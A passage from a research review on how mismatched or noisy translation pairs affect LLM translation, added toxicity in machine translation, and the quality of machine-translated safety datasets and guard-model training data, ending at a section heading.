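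Many developers also add parallel corpora on purpose. *Overestimation in LLM Evaluation* (2025) reserved 5% of its pretraining data for parallel text, which it describes as critical for translation in models of that size. Others add the pairs in continual pretraining, which trains a finished model further on new text. *From SALAMANDRA to SALAMANDRATA* (2025) describes a model trained this way on 6.57 billion sentence pairs in 38 European languages. Ji, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Massively Multilingual Adaptation of Large Language Models Using Bilingual Translation Data*, collected pairs in about 2,500 language combinations from NLLB and other public sources. They note that noisy pairs are a significant problem, but they cleaned the data largely by removing duplicates and lines with repeated words or characters, which would not catch a fluent mismatch.

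Finally, an LLM may see sentence pairs during fine-tuning, a shorter stage that prepares it for a particular task. An LLM needs very few pairs at this stage. Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Fine-Tuning Large Language Models to Translate*, fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 on 32 pairs. It then translated as well as or better than three general-purpose chat models of similar size. Using 1,024 pairs raised its COMET score by about 2 points, and using about 75,000 added only another half a point. Thirty-two sentence pairs can't teach a model a language, so the fine-tuning must mostly have shown it how to use what it had already learned.

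### Do the sentences have to match?

The most direct test is in *Just Go Parallel*, where Qorib, Li and Ng trained models with 1.1 billion parameters from scratch on up to 167 billion tokens. Most of the text was English, with Indonesian making up 0.19% of the ordinary web text and Chinese 0.12%. The team then replaced some of this text with 54.1 million Indonesian–English pairs and 33.9 million Chinese–English pairs, totaling about 4.5 billion tokens, and varied how and when the pairs appeared in training.

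The table gives BLEU scores for the seven settings. In each cell, the first score is for a prompt that only asks for a translation (zero-shot), and the second is for a prompt that also includes five example translations.

| How the parallel data was used | English–Indonesian | Indonesian–English | English–Chinese | Chinese–English |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not used | 2.49 / 2.60 | 1.52 / 0.97 | 0.80 / 0.79 | 1.30 / 0.83 |
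| Indonesian and Chinese sides only | 2.38 / 2.49 | 5.92 / 9.75 | 0.81 / 1.73 | 3.72 / 4.25 |
| Both sides, each sentence followed by an unrelated one | 1.98 / 3.31 | 14.69 / 13.90 | 1.01 / 3.76 | 4.50 / 2.69 |
| True pairs at the start of training | 7.42 / 25.41 | 5.57 / 21.02 | 9.64 / 18.61 | 2.71 / 7.09 |
| True pairs spread throughout | 21.95 / 31.80 | 27.48 / 33.66 | 12.08 / 23.21 | 7.40 / 12.51 |
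| True pairs at the end | 35.91 / 41.51 | 35.36 / 39.08 | 9.62 / 32.61 | 10.73 / 15.20 |
| True pairs at the end, one direction per model | 44.19 / 44.32 | 41.91 / 41.60 | 28.51 / 33.31 | 16.10 / 16.87 |

The models in the third and fifth rows were trained on the same sentences for the same amount of training. The only difference is whether each sentence was placed next to its translation or next to a random sentence. With random neighbours, the zero-shot score from English to Indonesian falls from 21.95 to 1.98, about what the model scores with no parallel data. The training data still contained the correct translation of every sentence, but the model couldn't use it.

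Translation from Indonesian to English suffered less, falling from 27.48 to 14.69. One possible reason is that the model was trained on so much English that it could produce a passable sentence even when it captured only the rough meaning of the Indonesian. Qorib and colleagues ran each setting only once because of the cost, so small differences in the table may be due to chance, but a drop of 20 points is much too large to explain that way.

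The order of training also mattered. When the true pairs came first, the model learned to translate, then lost the ability completely once those pairs ran out. The scores in the table come from the checkpoint (a saved copy of the model) that translated best on a separate set of sentences. If true pairs have the most influence near the end of training, mismatched pairs might too, but nobody has tested this.

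Direction mattered too. A model that had trained only on English-to-Indonesian pairs scored 44.19 in that direction and 0.07 in the other.

Shao and colleagues reached a similar conclusion from accidental bilingual text. For each of three language pairs, they trained models with 1.35 billion parameters on four versions of the same web text. The average BLEU score was 22.3 with all the bilingual documents and 9.8 without them. Putting back only the parallel documents raised it to 20.2, while putting back only the code-switching documents, which were five times as common, raised it to 12.4.

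So a tiny share of the text accounted for most of the difference. The models trained without bilingual documents failed in two ways. In a sample of 1,000 translations from English to German, the model trained without them wrote German only 43.6% of the time, compared with 86.6% for the model trained on everything. When it wrote German, its BLEU score was 7.7, compared with 17.4 for the other model.

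The model's German translations often left out details. The translation of "The students should receive a grant immediately" had no word for "immediately", and in another sentence "his kids" became "his family". These errors look just like partial mismatches, but the model had seen no bilingual documents, so it could not have learned them from mismatched pairs in such documents. A missing detail in an LLM's translation is therefore not in itself a sign of bad training pairs.

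Nguyen, Qorib and Ng (2026), in *OPENSEAL*, tested whether true pairs still matter for a larger model that has already had extensive training. They took OLMo 2, a mainly English model with 7 billion parameters trained on more than 4 trillion tokens, and continued its pretraining on 34.7 billion tokens. A quarter of this was English text meant to preserve the model's existing abilities. In one version, the rest consisted of sentence pairs, each in English and one of ten other languages, mostly from Southeast Asia. In another, they kept the English sentences and the layout but replaced each translation with unrelated text in the same language.

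| Main training text | From English (BLEU) | Into English (BLEU) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary text in the ten languages | 24.17 | 30.15 |
| Sentence pairs | 31.12 | 38.04 |
| English sentences with unrelated text | 22.03 | 23.19 |

Replacing the translations lowered scores by 9 points in one direction and 15 in the other. In both this experiment and the one in *Just Go Parallel*, the benefit of the pairs depended on the two sides matching.

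### Do mismatched pairs do harm?

The low scores of models trained on unrelated pairs could come entirely from the loss of true pairs. To measure the harm from the unrelated pairs themselves, we need to compare training on them with training on no pairs, or add them to a fixed set of true pairs.

Qorib and colleagues' second and third settings contain the same Indonesian and Chinese sentences, but only one puts unrelated English sentences next to them. The unrelated sentences did little or no damage. Zero-shot scores for translation from English barely changed, while the zero-shot Indonesian-to-English score rose from 5.92 to 14.69. With five examples in the prompt, only the Chinese-to-English score fell, from 4.25 to 2.69.

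OpenSeal suggests the opposite. The model trained on unrelated pairs scored 2 points lower when translating from English, and 7 points lower when translating into English, than the model trained on ordinary text in the ten languages. This is the best evidence that false pairs can harm an LLM in pretraining, but it isn't conclusive. About a third of the tokens in the pairs were English, so the model with unrelated pairs was probably trained on much less text in the new languages than the comparison model. All of its pairs were unrelated, which would never happen in a real corpus, and they made up three-quarters of its continued training, compared with less than 3% of all training text in the earlier experiment.

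OpenSeal's results for Tamil may be a better guide to real corpora. Nguyen and colleagues used 42.5 million English–Tamil pairs, probably nearly all from NLLB, where Ranathunga and colleagues' translators had judged about four in ten of a random sample completely wrong. The pairs evidently helped despite the errors. The model trained on them scored 33.45 from Tamil to English, against 21.83 for the model trained on ordinary text, and 17.58 against 7.73 from English to Tamil. But nobody trained a version on the correct Tamil pairs alone, so we don't know how much better it would have done.

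#### Are LLMs "quite resilient" to noisy pairs?

Qorib and colleagues also filtered their pairs by scoring each one with CometKiwi, a version of COMET that needs no human reference, and removing those below a cut-off they chose by reading examples. This removed 26% of the Chinese pairs and 71% of the Indonesian ones. They then trained a new model, using the remaining pairs at the end of training.

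| Direction | Zero-shot, unfiltered | Zero-shot, filtered | Five examples, unfiltered | Five examples, filtered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English–Indonesian | 35.91 | 36.20 | 41.51 | 40.50 |
| Indonesian–English | 35.36 | 35.17 | 39.08 | 37.71 |
| English–Chinese | 9.62 | 24.20 | 32.61 | 32.28 |
| Chinese–English | 10.73 | 10.60 | 15.20 | 14.83 |

From these results they conclude that LLMs of this size are "quite resilient to noisy data". The large gain in zero-shot translation into Chinese seems to contradict this conclusion, but it probably has little to do with how well the model knew Chinese. The unfiltered model scored 32.61 with five examples in the prompt, so it could already translate into Chinese but mostly failed to do so without examples. Filtering also raised the share of Chinese pairs from 39% to 62%, which might have made the model more likely to answer in Chinese.

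The small losses with five examples are harder to interpret because filtering removes correct pairs along with false ones. A drop of about 1 point could combine a larger loss from the missing correct pairs with a smaller gain from removing the false ones. To separate the two effects, the team would have needed a third model, trained after removing the same number of pairs at random.

The experiment also provides little evidence about mismatches specifically. Nobody checked how many of the removed pairs were misaligned and how many were just clumsy translations. Nearly half of the Chinese pairs came from United Nations documents, which tend to be well aligned. Both models were trained on any partial mismatches that CometKiwi missed. The result does support the narrower claim that a model of this size can do about as well when trained with the pairs CometKiwi rejects as without them, provided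 the prompt includes examples.

Lin, Martins and Schütze (2024), in *A Recipe of Parallel Corpora Exploitation for Multilingual Large Language Models*, seem to disagree, since they call filtering out noisy translations "essential". They fine-tuned BLOOM, a multilingual LLM with 7.1 billion parameters, on 10,000 pairs at a time from OPUS-100, a collection covering 100 languages. They tested it on translation, question answering and topic classification in five languages. The average score was 52.8 before fine-tuning, 53.2 after fine-tuning on unfiltered pairs and 53.9 after fine-tuning only on pairs with a CometKiwi score of at least 0.75.

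Filtering therefore added 0.7 points, more than fine-tuning without filtering had added. Removing short sentences or checking the language changed the average by 0.2 points at most. But these differences are small, and "essential" is too strong a word. Part of the evidence is also circular, because Lin and colleagues used CometKiwi both to choose the training pairs and to score the translations. The gains on the other tasks don't have this problem. For example, the score for translating single words into English rose from 52.6 to 53.7.

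In both papers, filtering changed most scores by about a point or less, so they differ more in how they describe the results than in the results themselves.

#### Adding known amounts of noise

*Analyzing the Effect of Noise in LLM Fine-tuning* (2026) offers a cleaner test because the researchers knew exactly which pairs were mismatched. They fine-tuned three models on English–French pairs after replacing 20%, 30% or 40% of the French sentences with unrelated ones. The table gives the BLEU scores.

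| Model | Before fine-tuning | No false pairs | 20% false | 30% false | 40% false |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 (124 million parameters) | 0.31 | 5.08 | 3.79 | 2.47 | 1.84 |
| Qwen2 (0.5 billion) | 18.34 | 44.80 | 43.52 | 42.44 | 42.68 |
| Llama 2 (7 billion) | 16.57 | 51.95 | 51.86 | 49.95 | 50.37 |

When 40% of the pairs were mismatched, Llama 2 lost only 1.6 points and Qwen2 about 2. GPT-2 lost nearly two-thirds of its score, but it could hardly translate in the first place. The team also retrained all of GPT-2's parameters, whereas for the other two models they trained only a small set of added parameters, which may have limited what those models could learn from the mismatched pairs.

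The losses for the two larger models are about the same size as those of conventional neural systems trained on shuffled pairs. The reason may also be the same: no single wrong answer recurs often enough for the model to prefer it. In sentiment classification, by contrast, the team swapped "positive" and "negative", so every false label for a given kind of review gave the same wrong answer. With 40% of the labels swapped, Qwen2's accuracy fell from 94.4% to 57.7%. This can't be the whole explanation, because Qwen2 also lost more in question answering than in translation, even though the team drew the wrong answers in question answering at random.

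Zhu and colleagues show what can happen when the errors follow a pattern. The noise in their experiments came from poor machine translation, including one version in which a program translated each training sentence word by word and kept the original word order. The phrase "misaligned languages" in their title refers to fine-tuning on one translation direction and testing on another, not to mismatched sentence pairs.

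After training on 1,024 English sentences with word-by-word German translations, Llama 2 translated other sentences in the same way. It did this even when translating into English, although only the German in its training pairs was flawed. For example, it turned a German sentence that means "I find that honestly very annoying" into "The find I honestly said very annoying." It had apparently learned that the task was to translate literally. Some of the damage appeared after training on just 32 pairs.

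Flawed translations into Hausa, a West African language in which Llama 2 had little ability, did less damage. Zhu and colleagues suggest that the model couldn't detect the flaws well enough to reproduce them. They measured how well Llama 2 translated between languages it could already handle, not how well it translated into Hausa, so this result isn't directly comparable with the seemingly opposite pattern in conventional systems, where false pairs did more harm in Sinhala than in German. As in conventional systems, flaws on the source side did much less harm than flaws on the target side.

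These results suggest that fine-tuning on unrelated pairs is less dangerous than fine-tuning on pairs with a consistent fault. For example, if the translations in a corpus regularly omit the second half of long sentences, an LLM might learn to shorten its translations. This is a plausible risk of partial mismatches, but neither study tested it.

#### The missing experiment

No published study appears to have added known amounts of partially mismatched pairs to an LLM's pretraining data and measured the effect. The closest experiments used meaningless text. *Do we really have to filter out random noise in pre-training data* (2025) trained several copies of GPT-2 on data with different amounts of random noise and found only a minor effect on the training loss. *An Empirical Study on Noisy Data and LLM Pretraining Loss Divergence* (2026) inserted random tokens into training text to study when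 such noise makes training unstable.

We can infer little about mismatched translations from either result. A model can learn to treat strings of random tokens separately because they look nothing like the text it has to produce, whereas a fluent sentence with the wrong date blends in with the text around it. The training loss is also a poor measure of this kind of error, since a wrong date affects only a few tokens in a sentence.

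There are reasons to expect either outcome. An LLM has often seen the same names and numbers in other text, which could help it learn the right translation despite some bad pairs. But Shao and colleagues found that most of the ability to translate came from about 0.3% of the training documents. If the errors are in that small share, the rest of the training data may not correct them.

### Do the effects extend beyond translation?

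Most abilities other than translation depend much less on whether the pairs match. In the OpenSeal experiment, replacing the translations with unrelated text made no significant difference on two multilingual tests, one on whether a sentence follows from another and one on cause and effect. On a third test, PAWS-X, the score fell from 64.70 to 62.45. PAWS-X measures whether a model can tell if two similar sentences mean the same thing, so one would expect true translations to help most there. The model trained on unrelated pairs still outscored the one trained on ordinary text, which got 60.08.

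Shao and colleagues found much the same when they removed all bilingual documents. Translation scores fell by more than half, but scores on most tests of reasoning and understanding changed by only a point or two. Some French scores changed more, but in both directions. One fell from 52.6 to 47.9, and another rose from 61.5 to 66.3. Two tests had the question and the passage in different languages. The average fell from 30.4 to 27.5 on one and rose from 21.7 to 23.2 on the other.

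To look for an explanation, they also compared sentence representations in a middle layer of each model and checked how often the closest sentence in the other language was the correct translation. It was for 93.7% of sentences in the model trained on everything and 92.5% in the model trained without bilingual documents. For single words, the figures were 68.7% and 55.1%. The second model could therefore match whole sentences almost as well without ever seeing translations side by side, but it was worse at matching words. A rough match may be enough to answer a multiple-choice question in another language, but translation requires finding the right word for, say, "immediately".

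This helps explain a result that at first seems to conflict with the translation experiments. Leino and Tiedemann (2026), in *On the limited utility of parallel data for learning shared multilingual representations*, trained four models with 1.4 billion parameters on 200 billion tokens of English and Finnish. Sentence pairs made up 0%, 1%, 2% or 5% of the data. The training data for all four models included text from the same parallel corpora, but the 0% model's data never paired a sentence with its translation.

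The four models ended up representing the two languages very similarly. On a measure of how closely English and Finnish representations correspond, all of them peaked at about 0.7. Models with parallel data had somewhat fewer neurons that responded mainly to one language, and the 5% model seemed to be ahead early in training, but the difference faded. Leino and Tiedemann measured whole sentences and didn't test translation, so their result doesn't rule out a large effect on the translation of individual words.

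They also didn't test the effect of noise. More than half of their pairs came from CCMatrix, the corpus with the most misaligned pairs in van Noord and colleagues' audit. That audit didn't cover Finnish, so the error rate in these pairs is unknown, but a cleaner corpus might have had a stronger effect.

*Just Go Parallel* is a partial exception. Its models did better on common-sense questions in Indonesian and Chinese when their training ended with true pairs. But those models were trained on very little other Indonesian or Chinese text, so the pairs were also their main source of those languages. By contrast, Shao and colleagues' models were trained on 60 billion tokens in each language. In English, matching made almost no difference, with an average score of 51.3% for true pairs spread throughout training and 50.6% for unrelated ones.

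Ji and colleagues also report that adding parallel data tends to help, especially in low-resource languages and in translation. But they trained the models with parallel data on 671 billion tokens and the others on 419 billion, so part of the gain could come from the extra training.

An LLM can learn to reason in a language mainly from machine translations, even when the originals rarely appear next to them. For *Multilingual Language Model Pretraining using Machine-translated Data*, Wang, Lu and colleagues (2025) translated educational English web pages into nine languages, one sentence at a time, and trained a model with 1.3 billion parameters on them. They shuffled the documents, so a page and its translation were rarely together. Across ten languages, the model averaged 45.1% on reasoning and understanding tests, close to the 45.7% of Gemma, which has twice as many parameters. In Swahili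 and Welsh, it did better than every model they compared it with.

Errors in translated fine-tuning data may not matter much for general tasks either. *Aligning Large Language Models to Low-Resource Languages through LLM-Based Selective Translation* (2025) compared fine-tuning a Hindi model on filtered and unfiltered translations of instructions and answers. Keeping the noisy translations didn't necessarily lower the model's scores, though filtering could make training more efficient.

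These tests mostly measure whether a model can understand a passage or choose a sensible answer. They wouldn't show whether it had learned a wrong date or name from a mismatched pair, because their questions don't cover the particular facts in the training sentences.

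## What happens to safety-relevant content?

A faulty translation can give readers an insult that the original didn't contain, or an instruction that is dangerously wrong. Developers also translate English examples of harmful requests to use as safety training or test data for LLMs, and a mistranslated request may no longer match its label.

### Critical errors and added toxicity

Researchers call a translation error critical if it could seriously harm the people who rely on the translation. Dropping the word "not" from a medicine leaflet is a critical error, and so is changing a dose of 5 mg to 50 mg. Other critical errors add toxic wording that the source lacks (added toxicity) or remove toxic wording that it contains (deleted toxicity). BLEU is a poor measure of critical errors because one wrong word lowers the score by about the same amount whether it is harmless or dangerous.

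Toxicity is easier to count than wrong doses because software can search for listed words. In the largest such test, *Toxicity in Multilingual Machine Translation at Scale*, Costa-jussà, Smith and colleagues (2022) translated 472,991 English sentences into 164 languages with a model from NLLB, the project behind the mined corpus of the same name. The sentences came from HolisticBias, which fills templates with nearly 600 descriptions of people, as in "I am a disabled parent." A program flagged any translation containing a word from that language's list of toxic terms. None of the English sentences contained a listed English term, so every flagged translation counted as added toxicity.

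The program flagged between 0% and 5% of the translations, depending on the language, with an average of 0.36%. The upper limit is partly artificial because the team dropped languages above 5%, judging their word lists to be faulty. All but 13 languages were below 1%. Six were above 2%: Luo, Tswana, Yoruba, Southwestern Dinka, Indonesian and Tok Pisin. All of these except Indonesian and Tswana are low-resource languages by the paper's definition.

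The rate also varied with the word used to describe a person. It was highest, at 3.0%, for nonsense words such as "blicket" and "coodle", which have no correct translation. Next came words for sexual orientation (1.5%), gender and sex (0.7%) and ability (0.4%).

Some words have much higher rates than these averages. In about 780 sentences containing the word "queer", Costa-jussà and colleagues counted 374 toxic mistranslations in Kinyarwanda, 218 in French, 201 in Basque and 24 in Catalan. Someone who describes themselves as queer would therefore get an offensive translation nearly half the time in Kinyarwanda and more than a quarter of the time in French.

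Native speakers checked every flagged translation in eight outputs, with very different results:

| Output language | Flagged translations | Confirmed as toxic | Confirmed, as a share of all sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kinyarwanda | 5,264 | 4,951 | 1.05% |
| Basque | 4,802 | 4,757 | 1.01% |
| Spanish | 1,827 | 1,827 | 0.39% |
| Western Persian | 1,192 | 765 | 0.16% |
| French | 898 | 897 | 0.19% |
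| Catalan | 158 | 158 | 0.03% |
| Chinese (simplified) | 49 | 20 | 0.004% |
| Chinese (traditional) | 0 | 0 | 0% |

In most of these languages the word lists were reliable, but more than half of the flags in simplified Chinese and more than a third in Persian were false alarms. The check didn't include any of the six languages with the highest rates. In Yoruba and Luo, most of the toxic words corresponded to a word in the sentence template, almost always "worst", as in "I think disabled parents are the worst." A single translation of "worst" could account for much of the toxicity in those two languages, or the lists might be too sensitive to it. The highest rates that people have confirmed are about 1%, as in Kinyarwanda and Basque.

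The lists can also miss toxicity. Reviewers looked at up to 300 unflagged translations per language and found missed terms in fewer than 3%, but they counted only other forms of words already on the list, not insults missing from it altogether.

HolisticBias is also an unusually hard test. When the same model translated the FLoRes test sentences, reviewers confirmed four toxic items in Kinyarwanda, one in simplified Chinese and none in the other six outputs. The rates above therefore apply to short conversational sentences about people's identities, many expressing love or hate, not to ordinary informational text.

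### Do mismatched pairs cause it?

Added toxicity can come from a mistranslation or a hallucination. In one mistranslation, the model translated "gangly" in "I'm a gangly child" as a Catalan insult. In a hallucination, the toxic word corresponds to nothing in the source, as when the French translation of "I love being chubby" included a vulgar word.

To find out how often hallucination might be the cause, Costa-jussà and colleagues estimated how much the source sentence contributed to each output word. They treated a contribution below 40% as a sign of hallucination. Among the words that translated a description, 54.4% of the toxic ones fell below that threshold, compared with 45.2% of the others. By this measure, nearly half of the toxic words are more likely to be mistranslations than hallucinations.

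The model used the source slightly less for toxic words, with an average source contribution of 40.1%, compared with 40.7% for other words. The paper's abstract stresses that this difference was statistically significant in 84% of languages, but with hundreds of thousands of sentences even a tiny difference can be significant. Overall toxicity was not higher in languages where the model used the source less (a correlation of 0.02) or where translations were worse (−0.06).

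If a swear word appears on only one side of a sentence pair, the pair is probably a mismatch or a bad translation. The NLLB project and later work at Meta therefore filtered out pairs with toxicity on one side but not the other, as Costa-jussà, Dale and colleagues (2024) explain in *Added Toxicity Mitigation at Inference Time for Multimodal and Massively Multilingual Translation*. For the 2022 paper, the team tested such a filter by counting the listed terms on each side of every training pair. They trained four models for each of eight language pairs: one on all the data, one without sentence pairs whose counts differed by more than one, one without sentence pairs whose counts differed at all, and one without any sentence pair that contained a listed term. The table shows how many toxic items the team detected in the translations using the word lists.

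| English into | No filter | Counts differ by more than one | Counts differ at all | Any listed term |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basque | 1,167 | 1,373 | 129 | 14 |
| Catalan | 1,910 | 1,483 | 360 | 0 |
| Chinese (simplified) | 101 | 14 | 1 | 0 |
| Chinese (traditional) | 17 | 22 | 0 | 0 |
| French | 7,168 | 6,071 | 966 | 1,182 |
| Kinyarwanda | 3,697 | 3,029 | 70 | 55 |
| Spanish | 2,320 | 1,171 | 247 | 0 |
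| Western Persian | 700 | 844 | 80 | 53 |

Removing every pair with unequal numbers of toxic terms cut detected toxicity by 81% to 100%. The looser filter, which keeps pairs with exactly one extra toxic term, cut it much less and increased it in three languages. That makes sense, because one extra term is enough to teach a bad translation. In seven of the eight languages, the stricter filter changed translation quality by at most 0.5 points on chrF, which scores overlapping character sequences from 0 to 100. In French, the score rose from 46.4 to 62.9. The unfiltered French model seems to have been faulty, so the large drop in toxicity for French is less reliable than the drops for the other languages.

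This is good evidence that uneven pairs cause added toxicity, since the team changed only the training data and the toxicity fell. But the result overstates how well the filter works, because the team used word lists both to choose which pairs to remove and to measure the outcome. A model might still produce insults that aren't on the lists. The experiment also can't show how many of the removed pairs were misaligned. Some may have been correctly matched sentences with a crude translation, or good translations of a swear word that was missing from one of the lists.

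M2M-100 also produced toxic sentences that exactly matched its crawled training data. Part of that data came from CCAligned. Van Noord and colleagues audited four corpora and found offensive or pornographic pairs almost only in CCAligned. In the four languages that all the corpora cover, they report such content in 6.2% of CCAligned pairs, compared with 0% to 0.8% in the others. The CCAligned rate varied widely by language, with 24 of the 200 Slovenian pairs affected but only 2 of the 200 Icelandic ones.

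Annotators marked a pair as offensive if either side was, so the 6.2% doesn't measure one-sided toxicity and would include a correctly translated pornographic advertisement. About a third of the CCAligned pairs in those languages had an alignment fault. If offensive pairs are misaligned as often as the rest, roughly 2% of the corpus would be both offensive and misaligned. By this rough estimate, a corpus of millions of pairs would contain tens of thousands of such examples.

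### Removing toxic words during translation

The drawback of filtering is that developers have to retrain the whole model. The 2024 paper describes an alternative called MinTox, which works during translation. MinTox first translates the sentence normally and checks the result against the word list. If it finds a toxic word, it checks the source too. If the source contains no toxic words, MinTox translates the sentence again with the word it found banned. If the source is also toxic, it keeps the translation, because a faithful translation should preserve insults.

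With a smaller NLLB model and 144 output languages, MinTox reduced added toxicity from 0.407% to 0.030% on HolisticBias and from 0.592% to 0.033% on FLoRes. Average BLEU on FLoRes fell from 17.96 to 17.29. The method was less effective for speech output, and in some tests it removed only about a quarter of the toxicity.

Banning a word sometimes corrects the meaning too. A speech translation model translated "I'm a stocky girl" into Spanish as "I'm a stupid girl", but with MinTox it produced the right word, "robusta". But the model can replace one toxic word with another, or spell the forbidden word with a different sequence of tokens. In the Catalan test, 18 of the 21 toxic translations that remained contained the same word for "crap". And if the first translation was a hallucination, the rest of the sentence may still not match the source after the offensive word is removed.

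### Critical errors that word lists can't find

Neither the filter nor MinTox can detect a missing "not" or a wrong dose, because no individual word is suspicious. Partial mismatches could plausibly cause such errors, for example if one side of a pair has the wrong number or lacks the condition that makes an instruction safe. As with other systematic errors, the risk is greatest if many similar pairs contain the same fault, such as when one website's leaflets regularly lack a warning in one language.

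Medical translation failed badly on the conversations in Dinka and Kanuri. But those languages have very little text, so we can't infer from those results how often mismatched pairs cause a wrong dose or a lost negation in languages that translation systems handle well. The same question applies to legal text, where losing a "not" can change what a contract requires.

Deleted toxicity has received less attention than added toxicity. The strict filter removes pairs in which only the source or only the target is toxic, but Costa-jussà and colleagues measured only the toxicity that models added. Deletion can also do harm, since a moderator who relies on translations to find threats may miss one that has been softened. Softening is a central problem in safety data for LLMs, because developers usually want a harmful request to remain harmful in translation.

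### Translated safety data

Safety training teaches an LLM to refuse harmful requests. Many developers add a guard model, a separate classifier that labels requests and answers as safe or unsafe. Most of the data for both is in English. Qin, Wang and colleagues (2026) note in *Multilingual Safety Alignment via Self-Distillation* that safety training in English transfers unevenly to other languages. Developers therefore translate the English data and usually keep the original labels.

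A translated safety dataset is in effect a small parallel corpus with labels attached, and a mistranslation can make a label false. For example, a question about selling drugs might become one about selling medicine but keep the label "harmful". A guard model trained on this example could learn to block innocent questions about medicine. If the example is in a test set, a helpful answer could look like a safety failure.

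MultiJail is a widely used test set of 315 harmful English prompts and their translations into nine languages. For *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?*, Zhang, Patel and colleagues (2026) asked native speakers to rate the Chinese, Thai and Bengali translations from 1 to 5. The raters judged 40 of the 945 prompt pairs poor or unintelligible and found notable problems in another 66, for a total of 11%. That is a high share for a dataset meant to have native-quality translations, although each language had only one rater.

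| English prompt asks about | Language | Translation asks about |
|---|---|---|
| Hot-wiring a car | Bengali | Warming up a car |
| Selling drugs to children | Bengali | Selling medicine to children |
| Drugging someone's drink | Chinese | Secretly drinking someone else's drink |
| Attacking a country with nuclear weapons | Bengali | Letting a country build nuclear weapons |

All four translations are milder than the original, and none is obviously odd to someone who reads only the translation. They are the same kind of partial mismatch that annotators find in web corpora, but they come from translation errors rather than alignment errors.

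#### How much do translation faults affect test results?

To see whether such faults explain why safety varies by language, Zhang and colleagues tested 61 model configurations (models combined with different sampling settings) in ten languages and collected 1.9 million responses. They fitted a statistical model to the results that separates several possible causes of an unsafe answer:

$$P(\text{safe}) = \sigma\big(\alpha_i\,[(\theta_j + \delta_{jL}) - (\beta_i + \gamma_L + \tau_{iL})]\big)$$

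The function σ converts any number into a probability. In the first bracket, which describes the LLM, $\theta_j$ is the general safety of model *j*, and $\delta_{jL}$ adjusts it for language *L*. In the second, which describes the prompt, $\beta_i$ is how hard it is to answer prompt *i* safely in English, $\gamma_L$ is the general difficulty of the language, and $\tau_{iL}$ is any extra difficulty of this prompt in this language. The factor $\alpha_i$ reflects how sharply a prompt separates safer models from less safe ones. If a mistranslation changes how models respond to one prompt, the effect should appear mainly in $\tau_{iL}$.

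Translation quality accounted for only about 1% of the variation in $\tau_{iL}$. The correlation between native speakers' ratings and the share of safe responses was 0.05. With automatic quality measures it was between 0.11 and 0.21, so better translations went with slightly safer responses. Large correlations were very unlikely, though, because almost nine in ten of the rated translations had no notable problems.

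Bad translations mattered more among the extreme cases. The prompts with the largest language-specific effects included six severe mistranslations, compared with about two expected by chance. The Bengali question about warming up a car got a safe response only 43% of the time. It is unclear whether the LLMs had guessed the prompt's intended meaning or the LLM that graded the responses had marked harmless answers as unsafe. Even in this case, mistranslation may not be the whole explanation, because the Thai version of the same prompt had nearly as large an effect and isn't on the list of severe mistranslations.

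Some of the English prompts had doubtful labels even before translation. An LLM rated 45 of the 315 prompts as benign or mostly harmless, including one that asks how to stop criminals from using the writer's credit card. Even accurate translation weakened some prompts. Native speakers reviewed 30 perfectly translated prompts with extreme effects and found a cultural or conceptual gap in 12, such as a reference to the US Social Security number.

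Zhang and colleagues also found that 22 of the 61 configurations were least safe in English, including all 16 from the Grok family. Models could have appeared safer in other languages because translation had made the prompts harmless, so the team read 300 prompts and responses from these configurations. The models had typically complied in English and refused in the other language, so they had still recognised the translated request as harmful.

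### Checking that a label still fits

*CultureGuard*, a method for building safety data, checks the label directly. Joshi, Paul and colleagues (2025) used it to turn an English dataset into one with 386,661 examples in nine languages, and trained a guard model on it. An LLM first adapts examples that depend on a particular culture, and Google Translate translates them. The pipeline then translates each example back into English, and an English guard model labels both the original and the back-translation. The pipeline keeps an example only if the two labels agree.

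Joshi and colleagues reason that a small change in meaning matters less than a change in the label. If a question about robbing a house becomes one about robbing a shop, it is still harmful and can still be used to train a guard model. The check would probably catch the change from "drugs" to "medicine" if the back-translation also contained "medicine" and the guard model classified the question as harmless.

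The check can fail at either translation step. The paper acknowledges that an error in the back-translation can remove a good example. An error in the first translation can also go unnoticed. For example, a translator might render "hot-wire" word for word into a phrase that means nothing to a native speaker, and the back-translation might turn that phrase back into "hot-wire". Both English versions would then get the label "unsafe", and the faulty example would stay in the dataset. A second filter, in which an LLM rates the translation itself, could catch this, but the team set its threshold low to avoid losing much data.

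Quality filtering raised the guard model's average F1 score on eight tests from 83.12 to 84.17. Five scores rose and three fell slightly, and half of the total gain came from one test, XSafety. The comparison covers the whole filtering step, so it doesn't show how much the label check contributed.

#### Does removing bad translations help?

*PolyGuard* gives reason to doubt that stricter filtering always helps. Kumar, Jain and colleagues (2025) trained guard models on 1.91 million examples in 17 languages, including 1.47 million machine translations with labels copied from English. To check the labels, they had three people judge the English and translated versions of 50 examples per language. Agreement between the majority labels for the two versions averaged 0.94 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. For a sample with equal numbers of safe and harmful examples,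 this means about 3% of the labels changed. Agreement was lowest for Japanese, at 0.76, or about six changed labels in 50.

Copied labels therefore seem to still fit the text fairly well after machine translation in these languages, all of which have plenty of text. The figure may be somewhat too high because the same people judged both versions and could have repeated their first answer. They also disagreed with one another a lot about what was harmful, with an alpha of only 0.46, and this disagreement may cause more label errors than translation does.

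Kumar and colleagues then trained a small classifier to recognise low-quality translations and removed the examples it rejected. The guard model based on Qwen2.5 got worse on most tests, while the one based on Ministral improved. They suggest that noisy translations helped the Qwen model because the tests themselves contain a lot of badly written text. But the classifier was right only 82% of the time, so it must have removed some good examples. The team also ran each evaluation only once, so some of the differences between the two models may be due to chance. The results suggest that a bad translation with the right label can still be useful for training a guard model. The experiment didn't separate the effect of removing such examples from the effect of removing mislabelled ones.

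Errors are harder to detect when the test data is also machine-translated. Bansal and Mishra (2025) trained *CREST*, a small guard model meant for 100 languages, on translations of an English dataset into 12 other languages. For languages other than English, they tested it on machine translations of English tests. They cross-checked only a subset of their translations with Google Translate. If a translation system softens the same phrase in both the training and the test data, a guard model can score well by learning the wrong label.

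Many LLMs also refuse to translate harmful text. *Aligning Large Language Models to Low-Resource Languages through LLM-Based Selective Translation* describes a Hindi model whose developers translated most of their data with an LLM but sent the unsafe examples, about 5% of the total, to Google's translation service. An LLM judge rejected half of the LLM's translations of the fine-tuning data and 55% of Google's, so the examples most relevant to safety went to the translator with the higher rejection rate. However, many of those rejections may have been for damaged code or formatting, and harmful requests rarely contain either.

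#### Making harmful intent survive translation

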